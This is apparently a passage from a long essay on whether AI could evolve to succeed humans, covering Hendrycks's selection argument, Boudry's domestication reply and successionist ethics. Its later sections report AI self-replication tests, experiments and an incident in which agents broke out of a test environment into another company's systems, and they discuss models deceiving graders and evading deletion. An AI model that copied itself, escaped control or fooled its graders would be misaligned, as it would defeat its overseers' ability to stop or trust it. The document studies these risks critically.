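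Farmer and Belin expected artificial organisms to evolve much faster than natural ones because their evolution would be partly Lamarckian. In their example, a giraffe decides that a longer neck would be useful to its offspring and changes their genes, rather than stretching its own neck and passing on the result. People would at first make such changes for machines, as car designers do when they alter a blueprint, and later the machines would make them for themselves. Farmer and Belin compared this acceleration to two earlier ones in evolution, which came with the first self-reproducing organisms and with human culture.

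This is a good description of how machines would probably improve, but it weakens the analogy with Darwinian evolution, which works without foresight. Drexler's engineers have to know what will be useful, as would a giraffe that redesigned its young.

Farmer and Belin used Moravec's work to estimate when computers would match the brain. They assumed 10¹⁰ neurons, each switching at 100 bits per second, which gives 10¹² bits per second for the whole brain. Computer power had been growing by a factor of 1,000 every 20 years, and at that rate they expected it to reach this figure by about 2025. They admitted that the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000, but this hardly matters when growth is exponential. If the brain is really *E* times as powerful as they assumed, the date moves by

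20 × log *E* ÷ log 1,000 years

An error of a factor of 10 costs under seven years, and an error of 1,000 costs only 20.

Farmer and Belin acknowledged that the formula makes such forecasts look safer than they are, because it covers only hardware. Software had no steady growth rate to extrapolate, and they could not tell whether it needed a few big discoveries or a long series of small ones. If a few big discoveries were enough, they expected artificial life to emerge fully by the middle of the twenty-first century.

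Some early writers on AI thought economic pressure would lead machines to succeed humans whether or not anyone studied the possibility. As one example, they cited the factories that made the Macintosh computer, which they described as "machines producing other machines" with virtually no human intervention. But people still designed those factories, supplied the parts and fixed the machines, so the factories were less independent than these writers suggested.

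Farmer and Belin were also more worried than Moravec. They feared that armies would build self-reproducing weapons that nobody could dismantle, even if everyone later agreed to. They warned that a war between artificial armies could destroy the people who started it and leave behind machines even more hostile than their makers. But they thought peaceful machines might become "glorious, enlightened creatures", and that it would be shallow to shun them without deeper thought. They said they had been intentionally provocative.

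Farmer and Belin's "Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution" cites Dawkins twice, for memes and for biomorphs, and Moravec for computer power. It credits Bernal with having anticipated self-reproducing machines in 1929. Its suggestion that we may be the first species to create its own successor sounds very like Butler's letter of 1863, but its reference list includes neither Butler nor Cairns-Smith. Butler may not have influenced the paper, since anyone who applies Darwin to machines is likely to write much the same sentence.

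### Minsky and Kelly

In "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?", published in *Scientific American* in October 1994, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued that robots would inherit the earth, but that they would be our children. Moravec and Drexler clearly influenced him. He borrowed Moravec's phrase "mind children" and had written the foreword to Drexler's *Engines of Creation*.

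But Minsky's argument is mostly about redesigning people. He wanted to replace worn-out parts of the brain, and he used an estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer to suggest that there was less to replace than one might think. Landauer had concluded from memory experiments that people retain only about two bits per second. For someone who learned at that rate for 12 hours a day for 100 years, the total would be

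2 × 43,200 × 36,500 ≈ 3.2 billion bits

This would fit on a compact disc. But the figure covers only what people can later show they remember. It leaves out the inherited structure of the brain and most of the skills that Moravec had found so hard to give a robot.

Minsky thought that people were still evolving, and faster than before, but no longer in the slow Darwinian way. The successors he described would be designed, and his argument doesn't require them to outbreed anyone, so it depends little on Dawkins's idea of replicators.

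Kevin Kelly, the first executive editor of *Wired*, used Dawkins more directly. In his book *Out of Control* (1994), he drew on the idea of memes to describe culture as a system that gradually takes over jobs from human biology, as when books store what people once had to remember. Kelly expected living things and machines to merge as machines became more lifelike and engineers redesigned organisms. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), he treated technology as a seventh kingdom of life, much as Butler had treated machines as a new kingdom. But Kelly's theory describes partnership rather than replacement, because the culture that takes over people's work still exists in people.

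### Joy's warning

In April 2000, *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy had met the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference in 1998 and read part of his forthcoming book, which predicted that people would merge with intelligent machines. He then read Moravec's *Robot*. Kurzweil and Moravec both meant to encourage their readers, but they alarmed Joy.

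He was struck by Moravec's remark that biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors. Moravec's example was South America, where most of the native marsupials died out after a land bridge let in mammals from the north. This precedent is weaker than it sounds, because more than a hundred species of opossum still live in Latin America, and one has spread north as far as Canada. Whether a species survived depended on whether the newcomers competed for the resources it needed, as in the ecologists' model of competition.

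Joy's own argument was about replication. He compared nuclear weapons with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. A bomb explodes once, and building one takes rare materials and a large organisation. An engineered microbe or a self-copying machine could multiply after its release, and a small group might be able to make one with little more than knowledge. Joy therefore proposed that people give up certain kinds of research.

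Joy's point about accidents and attacks is strong, and like the threat of grey goo, it doesn't depend on evolution. But he grouped together very different technologies. Engineered microbes already copy themselves, while robots do not, and Joy relied on Moravec and Drexler for the claim that robots soon might.

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied that Joy had predicted how technology would change but assumed society would stay the same, although laws, markets and public opposition would affect what people built. They were right that he had neglected these influences, but their answer applies better to companies that want customers than to someone who wants to do harm.

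### Reviewers, and a visitor to the laboratory

The first reviewers of *Mind Children* mostly argued about minds. Leithauser found the book thought-provoking on every page and Moravec's account of robot vision convincing. But he noticed that Moravec introduced a robot's "pleasure" and "pain" in quotation marks, as names for two kinds of signal, then dropped the quotation marks and treated the signals as real pleasure and pain. Leithauser also suggested that people who made themselves immortal might make humanity extinct, because mortality affects so much of human life.

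Others were much harsher. Platt reports that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called Moravec's book as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that the physicist Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" in a long essay about some of Moravec's ideas. Vinge meant it as praise when he said that Moravec was beyond the wildest extremes of other optimists. Moravec answered several of his critics, including Penrose and the philosophers Colin McGinn and John Searle, in letters he posted on his website.

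The most useful criticism of the evolutionary argument came from Paul Fernhout, who spent nine months of 1986 as a visitor in Moravec's laboratory while Moravec was writing *Mind Children*. In *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?* (Fernhout, 2008), an essay from around 1992 that he posted online much later, he recalls a researcher in the laboratory telling him that intelligent robots would make humans obsolete in about fifty years. It scared Fernhout that the man thought this was good and was working hard to bring it about.

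Fernhout went on to study ecology and evolution, and his reply is about the hydra, a freshwater animal about five millimetres long. It has no brain, yet it catches prey with its tentacles, shrinks when food is short and multiplies quickly when food returns. A bigger brain would use energy and might slow its reproduction. He concluded that intelligence is not the same as being well adapted, and that a species can give rise to a new one and live on beside it, sometimes outlasting it.

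Fernhout's comparison with hydras answers Farmer and Belin's remark that no species has persisted forever, which is true but doesn't establish what replaces a species or when. It also shows why Moravec was wrong to talk of an evolutionary race, since hydras and people are not racing. But Fernhout saw that the comparison doesn't mean people are safe. Intelligent machines would have little reason to compete with hydras, whereas he thought they might want many of the same things as humans. In his worst case, people survive in a machine civilisation as cockroaches do in cities.

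He had also built a simulation of self-copying robots, and found it much easier to make them vicious than cooperative. When he presented it at a conference in 1988, someone from the Army, a co-sponsor, patted him on the back and told him to keep up the good work. He stopped working on the simulation. This is only his recollection, but it shows that people close to Moravec took the forecast seriously enough to change what they worked on, some to help bring it about and others to avoid doing so.

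### Lanier's attack

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, published "One Half of a Manifesto" on the website Edge in 2000. In it he criticized a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism". He thought its followers believed that people are nothing more than patterns of information, that Darwin's theory is the best description of all creativity and culture, and that faster computers will make software better as well as quicker. His targets included Dawkins and the writers on robots.

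Lanier's main practical objection was that software doesn't improve with hardware. Programs become slower and more bloated as computers become faster, and large ones break in ways that nobody understands. Machines that depended on such programs would crash long before they took over. This was a fair answer in 2000 to anyone who forecast intelligence from hardware alone. It is much weaker now, because the strongest AI systems learn most of their abilities from data instead of having programmers write them line by line.

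His objection to treating Darwin's theory as an explanation of everything has lasted better. Evolution by selection is one way to produce something complicated, and a writer who uses the word "evolution" for product design, cultural change and the spread of copied files can make three different processes look like one. Moravec did this when he told Platt that progress "really is evolution" because it is the selection and growth of information passed from one generation to the next.

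### Why the story appealed

The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich did fieldwork among artificial-life scientists at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico in the 1990s. In *Silicon Second Nature* (1998), he argued that they built their own culture's assumptions about creation, family and competition into their simulated worlds, then treated them as facts of nature when they found them there. A programmer who sets up a world, puts the first creature in it and watches its descendants struggle is retelling a familiar creation story, and some of the scientists compared themselves to gods.

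In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others with Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He argued that both treat the present world as unsatisfactory and expect a new one to replace it soon, which people will enter in purified, immortal bodies. Geraci visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute and found that such ideas mattered little to most people's daily work there. He thought they did more for the field's prestige and helped researchers win public support and money.

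Moravec told Platt that he had grown up Catholic and rebelled as a teenager, but that his ideas about resurrection were in some ways close to those of early theologians. He expected future machines to recreate dead people in simulations. Platt also asked whether Moravec's love of robots was a substitute for the children he could not have after cancer treatment. Moravec said no, since he had been obsessed with robots long before then.

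Helmreich and Geraci explain why people might want to believe in succession, and why forecasts about replicators so often end with immortality, which Dawkins's theory does not offer to anyone. But Moravec's motives don't affect whether machines can make their own chips, and a religious pattern in a forecast is a reason to check its premises rather than reject them. Joy's essay, which warns against succession, has a similar pattern, with an approaching catastrophe and a call to renounce forbidden knowledge.

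## Whether today's AI systems are replicators

Moravec expected machines to carry human culture on their own once they could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, already carry a great deal of culture. To make one, a company runs a huge amount of text through a network of simple calculations and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts the text well. Further training rewards useful answers. When people give a model tools and let it work through long tasks, they call it an agent.

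Whether today's AI systems are replicators depends on which part of the system we mean. The candidates are the weights file, the training method, the software around the model and the texts that models pass on.

### Weights, methods, code and texts

Computers can copy a model's weights exactly, and a company may run the same file on thousands of machines. People introduce variation by fine-tuning, which means training a copy a little further for some purpose. When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can fine-tune them and publish the result for someone else to fine-tune again, so each version inherits changes from the one before. But results a model produces during a conversation are lost unless someone stores them, much as a stick insect that loses a leg doesn't pass the loss on to her daughters.

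The weights are also active replicators, because they determine what the model does, and people make more copies of models that do useful things. Weights tolerate small changes better than ordinary programs do. Engineers often round them off to save memory, and the model usually still works. Farmer and Belin were looking for this kind of robustness.

But a popular model may leave no descendants, because developers often start a large new model from random numbers instead of copying its predecessor's weights. The training method survives instead. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, quotes Drexler's remark that selection in AI development acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures—not whole systems facing survival pressures." Researchers copy a method when the models it produces do well, so the method is the replicator and the model is its interactor. The copying is loose, though,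 because engineers rebuild a method from a published description and combine it with others, as Sperber's experienced cook does with a recipe.

The program around a model gives it instructions and tools, and the model could write a new version of that program and run it. That would come close to meeting Blackmore's condition for a third replicator, which is that machines do all the copying, varying and selecting. But many agents rely on sending requests to a model on a company's servers. Like the parasites in Tierra, they depend on something they don't contain, and the company can cut them off.

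Models can also pass texts to each other without human involvement. Suppose each agent in a team copies some of the notes it receives into the notes for the next agent. A note that begins "Important: keep this" might outlast a more useful one, which would make it an active replicator. But models often paraphrase instead of copying exactly. And because developers train them on much the same text, they may produce similar wording independently, just as people can draw similar stars without copying one another.

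### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that selection could make AIs dangerous whichever way they pass on their features. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher at the Center for AI Safety. His argument has five premises:

1. There will be many AI agents, and they will differ.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones.
3. Some kinds of agent will spread more than others.
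4. Competition between companies and between countries will weaken people's safety measures, so natural selection may become the main influence on AI.
5. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and the exceptions are unlikely to protect humans.

He concluded that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, and that humans could become a "second-class species".

The first three premises are Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and AIs meet them. But Hendrycks counts any influence of earlier AIs on later ones, including imitation, as inheritance. Such influence is enough for some selection, though improvements tend to fade when offspring resemble their parents only loosely.

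Hendrycks also expects AIs to go through millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime. One generation a minute would produce about 37 million in 70 years. If each generation is a new large model that takes six months to develop, there would be only 140. By Yudkowsky's figures, a single gene with a slight advantage needs far more generations than that to spread. Small programs and notes could go through generations much faster, so the speed depends on which candidate replicator is evolving.

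Hendrycks supports the fourth premise by comparing old AI systems with new ones. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Newer systems learn from data and can do far more, but their developers don't fully understand them. Developers accepted this because they wanted the performance. This is good evidence that competition can make AI less safe, but Hendrycks's example of aviation shows that it doesn't always do so. Airlines compete hard, yet he reports that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent in 20 years under strict regulation.

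The fifth premise depends on what "selfish" means. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whatever the AI intends, so an AI that takes someone's job may be selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, even counts AIs as selfish if they help people develop more intelligent but less understandable AIs. Such a broad definition makes it easy to show that selection favours selfishness, but Hendrycks's conclusion that AIs will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans" doesn't follow from that.

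He has a better argument about rules. Suppose some companies tell their agents never to break the law, and others only tell them not to get caught. The second kind of agent has more options, so it may earn more, and other companies will copy it. Whether cheating spreads depends on the penalties. If cheating earns an extra 5 units per deal, 2 per cent of cheats are caught, and the fine is 200 units, cheats gain 1 unit per deal on average and spread. They lose 1 unit on average and become rarer if the fine is 300.

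Hendrycks also doubts that the processes that produce altruism in animals would help people. Hamilton's rule shows why kin selection wouldn't. Copies of the same model share all their weights, so their relatedness, *p*, would be 1 with each other but 0 with any human.

### Breeding or wild evolution?

The main reply to Hendrycks is *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich. They point out that Lewontin's conditions do not specify who or what does the selecting. Dogs vary, inherit their features and leave different numbers of puppies, so they meet the conditions. But people have often killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding, and many breeds are meek as a result. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts with a definition of natural selection that includes selective breeding, then draws conclusions that are true only of blind selection.

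Their test for domestication is whether people control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AI systems still count as domesticated by this test, since people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. AI development also differs from typical natural selection because engineers plan their changes, sometimes redesign a system completely, and borrow ideas from rivals.

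This is a good answer to the claim that selection will automatically make AIs selfish. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that it doesn't show AIs will be safe. Armies could develop AIs to kill, just as people have bred some dogs to fight.

Breeders also get traits they didn't choose. *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution* (2009) treats breeding as a special case of natural selection, and notes that breeders may unknowingly favour a trait because it is correlated with one they want. For example, people who bred bulldogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Hendrycks gives a similar example from AI. Developers want models to tell the truth, but they reward answers that people believe, so training can teach a model to say what people expect to hear. This fault is serious, but it is very different from a desire for power.

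### Could AIs escape their breeders?

*Evolvable AI* (April 2026), by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, uses a similar distinction. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry is the biologist who worked with Maynard Smith on replicators. In the paper's "breeder" scenarios, people choose the selection criteria and control reproduction, while in its "ecosystem" scenarios, AIs reproduce in open environments without human control.

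They think the first kind of scenario could turn into the second. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises two of their reasons. One is that imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The other is that AI developers want intelligence, which might help an AI deceive them, whereas the traits farmers want, such as high milk yield, don't help a cow escape. An AI would not need human-level intelligence to be dangerous, since even the rabies virus can manipulate mammals.

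The comparison with antibiotics works only if AIs already reproduce by themselves. Suppose people try to delete a million AIs, one of which can evade deletion, and each sweep removes 999 in every 1,000 of the rest. After two sweeps, only the evader and about one ordinary AI are left. The evader's descendants could soon number a million if it can copy itself, but it remains a single program if only people can copy it. The argument about intelligence is stronger because it suggests how an AI might gain control of its own copying.

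Boudry replied in the same journal that AI was much further from uncontrolled evolution than they suggested. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that developers of increasingly complex AIs will have to judge them by their behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare disasters. Boudry pointed out that dog breeders did not understand genetics either. But every copy of a model has the same faults, so those faults can affect far more people than one dog's mistake. To be 95 per cent sure that a model fails less than once in 100,000 tasks, testers need about 300,000 tasks without a failure. A model that failed once in 100,000 tasks and did 10 million tasks a day would fail 100 times a day on average.

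They also disagree about deception. Boudry argues that a moth's false markings are deceptive because they help the moth's genes to spread, whereas a model in use gains nothing of this kind from deceiving anyone. This overlooks the effect of training. If a false answer satisfies the grader, the weights change so that similar answers become more likely, and the developer may release that version. But this rewards fooling the grader rather than staying in existence, so Boudry is right that it need not produce a drive for survival.

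Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) add that regulators need a way to measure when a system becomes able to evolve. They would examine the whole system around a model, which makes sense if the program or its stored notes could evolve while the weights stay the same.

### Humans and AI as one individual

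The biologists Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, suggest that instead of AI replacing humans, the two could come to depend on each other so much that selection acts on the combination. Their main precedent is the origin of complex cells, when one microbe began to live inside another. The inner microbe's descendants are the mitochondria that supply our cells with energy, and neither partner can now live alone.

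Rainey (2025), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes three routes. In the first, a centralised AI affects how people live, and so how selection acts on them, but doesn't reproduce with them. This route is the closest to the present situation, and it produces no new individual. In the second, AIs form reproducing lines that live in partnership with people. In the third, AIs become part of how each child develops. Rainey's earlier article, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggested a mechanism by which parents' AI devices could copy their contents to the devices their children inherit.

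Selection could act on the combination of humans and AIs only if children inherited their family's AI. If children switch to whichever AI is popular, as they do with phones, an AI's success has little to do with how many children its users have. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, Rainey's more recent work sets out how people could recognise a merger but does not predict one.

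A merger might not be much better for people than succession. Human mitochondria have only 37 genes of their own left, and the cell's nucleus controls most of what they need. Humans could survive as part of a new individual and have very little say in what it does.

### Reproduction without people

Whether AIs could succeed humans on their own depends on Moravec's three conditions. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* describes a meeting at which Minsky, the computer scientist John McCarthy and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The author objected that computers would first have to learn to replicate themselves completely without human intervention.

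The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests parts of this ability. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers simplified tasks in which a model tries to spread to other computers. Success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. It had no evidence that any model had tried to copy itself spontaneously.

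AISI also warns that a model which passes a test of each step may still fail at the whole task. Suppose copying takes five steps, and a model has a 60 per cent chance of completing each. If the chances are independent, it completes all five about 8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵). A copy that made ten attempts before somebody shut it down would leave 0.78 copies on average, so the line would die out. With 13 attempts it would leave 1.01, and the line could slowly grow. A modest improvement in ability, or slower detection, could therefore turn a line that would die out into one that could grow.

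Newer results are more worrying. In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting. They also cite experiments by Air and colleagues, in which models broke into other computers and copied themselves there. Müller and colleagues accept that this ability did not evolve, but they think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to start. Models are also getting better at the skills needed to break into computers. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Two later models exceeded this trend.

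In 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay thought this attack showed that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed. But an agent can break into another company's computers without reproducing. If its weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can still stop it by switching off the model.

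Another commenter, on Boudry's website, pointed out that computer viruses have been spreading since the 1980s without taking over the internet. This is somewhat reassuring, because security companies would fight a self-copying AI too. But programmers make most of the improvements to viruses, while an AI that could write programs might improve its own methods. A large model could hide on fewer computers than a virus, though, because it needs far more memory and computing power.

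### Improvement without people

AI systems now write much of the code at the companies that develop them. According to AISI's December 2025 report, models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, up from less than 5 per cent in late 2023. But developing a new model also requires somebody to decide what to try and which results to trust.

Müller and colleagues, like Farmer and Belin, expect evolving AIs to improve faster than living things. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains that such AIs could pass on what they had learned and design useful changes instead of waiting for random mutations. Boudry and Friederich think the idea of AIs that redesign themselves is speculative and poorly understood.

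Even if AIs did all the work of developing new AIs, a replicator wouldn't necessarily be improving its own chance of being copied. If Claude helps to design a successor that starts from random weights, Claude's weights may leave no descendants. The training methods and code it worked on will survive, as a celibate teacher's ideas may survive in his pupils. Boudry and Friederich add that an AI that planned its own improvements would be using foresight, so the process still wouldn't be blind evolution.

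### Who maintains the machines?

AI systems are furthest from meeting the maintenance condition. Nvidia designs most of the chips that run large models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them with lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands. AI helps with some of the design, but people build and repair the factories and mine the materials. They also run the power stations, maintain the grid and replace broken parts in the data centres.

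If 5 per cent of a data centre's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would have failed after about 14 years. The power supply or the cooling would probably fail much sooner. An AI that copied itself to every data centre in the world would have the same problem, because copying its weights does not make more chips.

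## Whether succession would be good

Even if machines learned to repair and replace one another and could carry on without people, it would still be an open question whether anyone should be glad. Moravec forecast that robots would displace us and looked forward to it, while Joy took the forecast from him and was alarmed. They disagreed mostly about what is worth having in the future, and no fact about how fast machines can copy themselves would settle that.

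Phrases such as "the next stage of evolution" make the forecast and the judgement easy to confuse, because they describe an order of events and also hint at progress. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines can learn from rewards, separates the two more carefully than most. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave his forecast in four steps:

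1. There is no consensus about how the world should be run, and nobody is in a position to impose one.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession to AI or to AI-enhanced people is inevitable. He added that it could turn out well or badly, then argued that people should feel positive about it.

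"Inevitable" is too strong. Governments that agreed on little else agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, so people can stop a particular technology without agreeing on how to run the world. The fourth step is also doubtful as a general rule, since the most powerful people are not usually the cleverest. Even someone who accepts the whole forecast needs a separate argument that the result would be good.

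### The argument from children

The usual argument compares machines to children:

1. Machines would inherit human culture, so they would be our descendants even without our DNA.
2. Good parents hope that their children will surpass them.
3. We should feel the same way about descendants who inherit our culture as about those who inherit our genes.
4. The machines' success would therefore be our success, even if they replaced us.

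Moravec gave this argument to Platt in 1995. He called robots "a continuation of us" and said that they would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults. He expected the takeover to be "swift and painless", and thought that the machines would take an interest in us as their ancestors. He also made the practical argument that machines could survive disasters that might sooner or later kill all humans, such as an ice age, a comet, an incurable disease or a change in the sun.

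Sutton thinks people should be proud of bringing about one of the great stages of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He told Patel that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to be horrified by them. He also described the change as a move away from replication. He calls people, animals and plants replicators, in a looser sense than Dawkins's, because they can make more of themselves without understanding how they work. He said future AIs may not be replicated at all, because other AIs will design them. He therefore welcomes succession without relying on the idea of a genetic takeover.

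Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants more from a successor than kinship with humans. His podcast The Trajectory has a series called "Worthy Successor", about which intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. According to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox article of May 2026, the former congressman Brad Carson argued there that AI could be just a tool, and Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (Shapiro, 2026), a critical but fairly sympathetic essay, summarises Faggella's view as the claim that humans have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

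### Spreading is not a merit

Early in *The Selfish Gene*, long before the current debate, Dawkins rejected one quick argument that succession would be good when he wrote that he was not advocating "a morality based on evolution". He ended the 1976 edition, "We, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators." By replicators he meant memes as well as genes. Neither can look ahead, but people can imagine where selfish behaviour will lead and agree to avoid it.

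Critics including the neuroscientist Steven Rose thought this ending contradicted the rest of the book. If genes built our brains, they asked, what part of us is free to rebel? Dawkins answered in the 1989 edition that genes influence behaviour without determining it, and that people already rebel in a small way whenever they use contraception. That answer is enough here, because the argument requires only that people can judge a replicator by something other than how well it spreads, as they do when they treat an infection.

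In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler applied the same point to machines. He wrote that "grey goo", self-copying machines that wiped out life, might be "superior" in an evolutionary sense, but he saw no reason to value it "merely because it could spread".

Neither Dawkins nor Drexler showed that machine successors would be worthless. An intelligent machine might be wonderful for reasons unrelated to how many copies of it exist. But anyone who argues that succession would be good has to give those reasons, and the machines' success in outcompeting humans is not one of them.

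Inevitability isn't a reason to welcome succession either. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton suggests seeing AI as a stage that the universe was bound to reach, and concludes that people should embrace it with courage and pride. This doesn't follow, because everyone's death is inevitable and doctors are still right to postpone it. If people can affect when succession happens or what kind of machines succeed them, they have good reason to be choosy.

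### What happens to the parents

Moravec's comparison with children overlooks that parents usually die of age or illness, not because their children displace them. Humanity as a whole does not age in this way. It could keep producing new generations for as long as the Earth remains habitable, and succession would prevent those generations from being born. In Moravec's own scenario, people disappear because the machines eventually want the Earth for themselves.

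*Why I am not a successionist*, a post on a discussion site, contrasts our ape ancestors, who gradually changed into us, with imagined chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The chimpanzees could say that they had raised their successors, but it would be odd to call this the chimpanzees' success. The post allows that if human extinction were nearly certain anyway, it would be worth trying to build a good successor.

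The danger of a disaster, such as Moravec's comets, is a reason to have some machines that could survive one, and perhaps to give them our libraries, but not a reason for them to replace people before it happens. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* makes a similar point about an imaginary forest with glowing mushrooms, trees that are easy to climb and no mosquitoes. Such a forest would be delightful, but nobody would have to replace all the existing forests with it.

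Patel objected that kinship is not enough even among humans. The Nazis were human, he said, but we would not be comfortable handing power to the next generation if we knew they would be Nazis. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over who controls nations or atom bombs. He thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change, and that people should not feel entitled to the future just because they were here first. Patel answered that many Russians had good reason to want change before the revolution but should have asked what kind of change was on offer. Patel was right, and Sutton partly agreed, accepting that people should try to make the future good, as parents teach their children general principles, and that any change should be voluntary.

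Succession would be much easier to accept if it were voluntary. If everyone chose to become a machine, and the procedure really preserved them, nobody would have been displaced. Moravec told Platt that he was only offering people a choice in a free market, though when Platt asked about people who did not want this kind of progress, he said, "they'll get used to it!" But Moravec's scenario isn't voluntary. Although people choose to buy the household robots, nobody chooses the machines that then take over from space.

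The first premise, that machines would inherit our culture, is also weaker than it looks. It fits today's language models, which learn from human writing. But Sutton expects future AI to learn from its own experience, and he told Patel that the game-playing program AlphaZero improved on its predecessor because it used no human knowledge. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so it inherited the rules of Go from us but nothing of how people had played it. A successor trained this way would be our offspring in the sense that we had built it, but it would carry on little of our culture.

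Even an AI that started with human values might lose them. Sutton suggested that an AI could send out copies of itself to learn about different subjects and then absorb what they had learned. He warned that the new material might contain viruses or hidden goals that would change the original or take it over. He was worried about the AI, but such changes could also erase whatever it had inherited from us.

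### Successors without experience

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how competition would affect such values in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He argued against the belief that evolution tends towards better forms of life. Evolution has produced creatures that think, love and make music, but only because these abilities helped our ancestors to reproduce or came along with others that did. If something else became more competitive, evolution could remove these abilities.

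Bostrom described two ways in which this could happen. In the first, minds run on computers and can be separated into parts. Instead of using their own abilities, someone can hire a specialised module for arithmetic, for language and eventually for making decisions. Standard modules work together better, so the most productive systems are combinations of them that no longer resemble a human mind. Such systems might not be conscious, and the economy could then produce brilliant science and engineering while nobody in it felt anything.

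In Bostrom's second scenario, the successors remain conscious but do nothing except work. Humour, play, art and conversation might survive only if they were useful enough to justify the time and resources they take. Bostrom considered the possibility that they would be. People may have evolved some of these habits as displays of health, because it is hard to be witty or to dance well without a healthy brain and body. But machines might prove their abilities with less effort, for example by letting others inspect their code.

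A small cost is enough for competition to matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that machines that only work increase their wealth by 10 per cent a year, while those that also make music manage 9 per cent. If the first kind starts with a thousandth of all wealth, its share reaches half after *t* years, where

(1.10 ÷ 1.09)ᵗ = 999

This gives about 756 years. The musicians have been getting richer throughout, but if land and energy are limited, they will be able to afford less and less of both.

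Bostrom proposed changing which kinds of machine evolution favours. In the example, a yearly tax of about 0.9 per cent on the wealth of the machines that only work would cancel their advantage. But if one country refused to collect it, those machines would grow faster there and eventually outweigh all the others. Bostrom therefore argued that if evolution were heading in this direction, the only remedy might be to control it through global coordination. He thought this would require a "singleton", a single decision-making authority at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship.

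Sutton, by contrast, opposes central control based on fear. In a talk reported in Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he said that both AI and human flourishing could come from "decentralized cooperation". He has a point, since an authority strong enough to steer the evolution of all intelligent life could do terrible things and might be impossible to remove. But his alternative does not answer Bostrom, because unconscious machines could also cooperate, and decentralised cooperation would not favour the conscious ones.

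The better reply to Bostrom is that his scenarios require the successors to actually evolve. Successors that copied themselves exactly, or that deliberately kept whatever they valued, might never drift this way, just as error checks would stop Drexler's machines from evolving. Bostrom presented the scenarios only as possibilities, but they are enough to show that something could outcompete us without being worth having. Hendrycks later expected competition among AIs to favour selfish ones.

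### The charge of species loyalty

Defenders of succession often answer that their critics are loyal to their own species. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalls that at a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and accused Musk of being "speciesist" for treating some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes a cruder version from Faggella, who denies that opposable thumbs will be the source of all moral value until the end of the universe.

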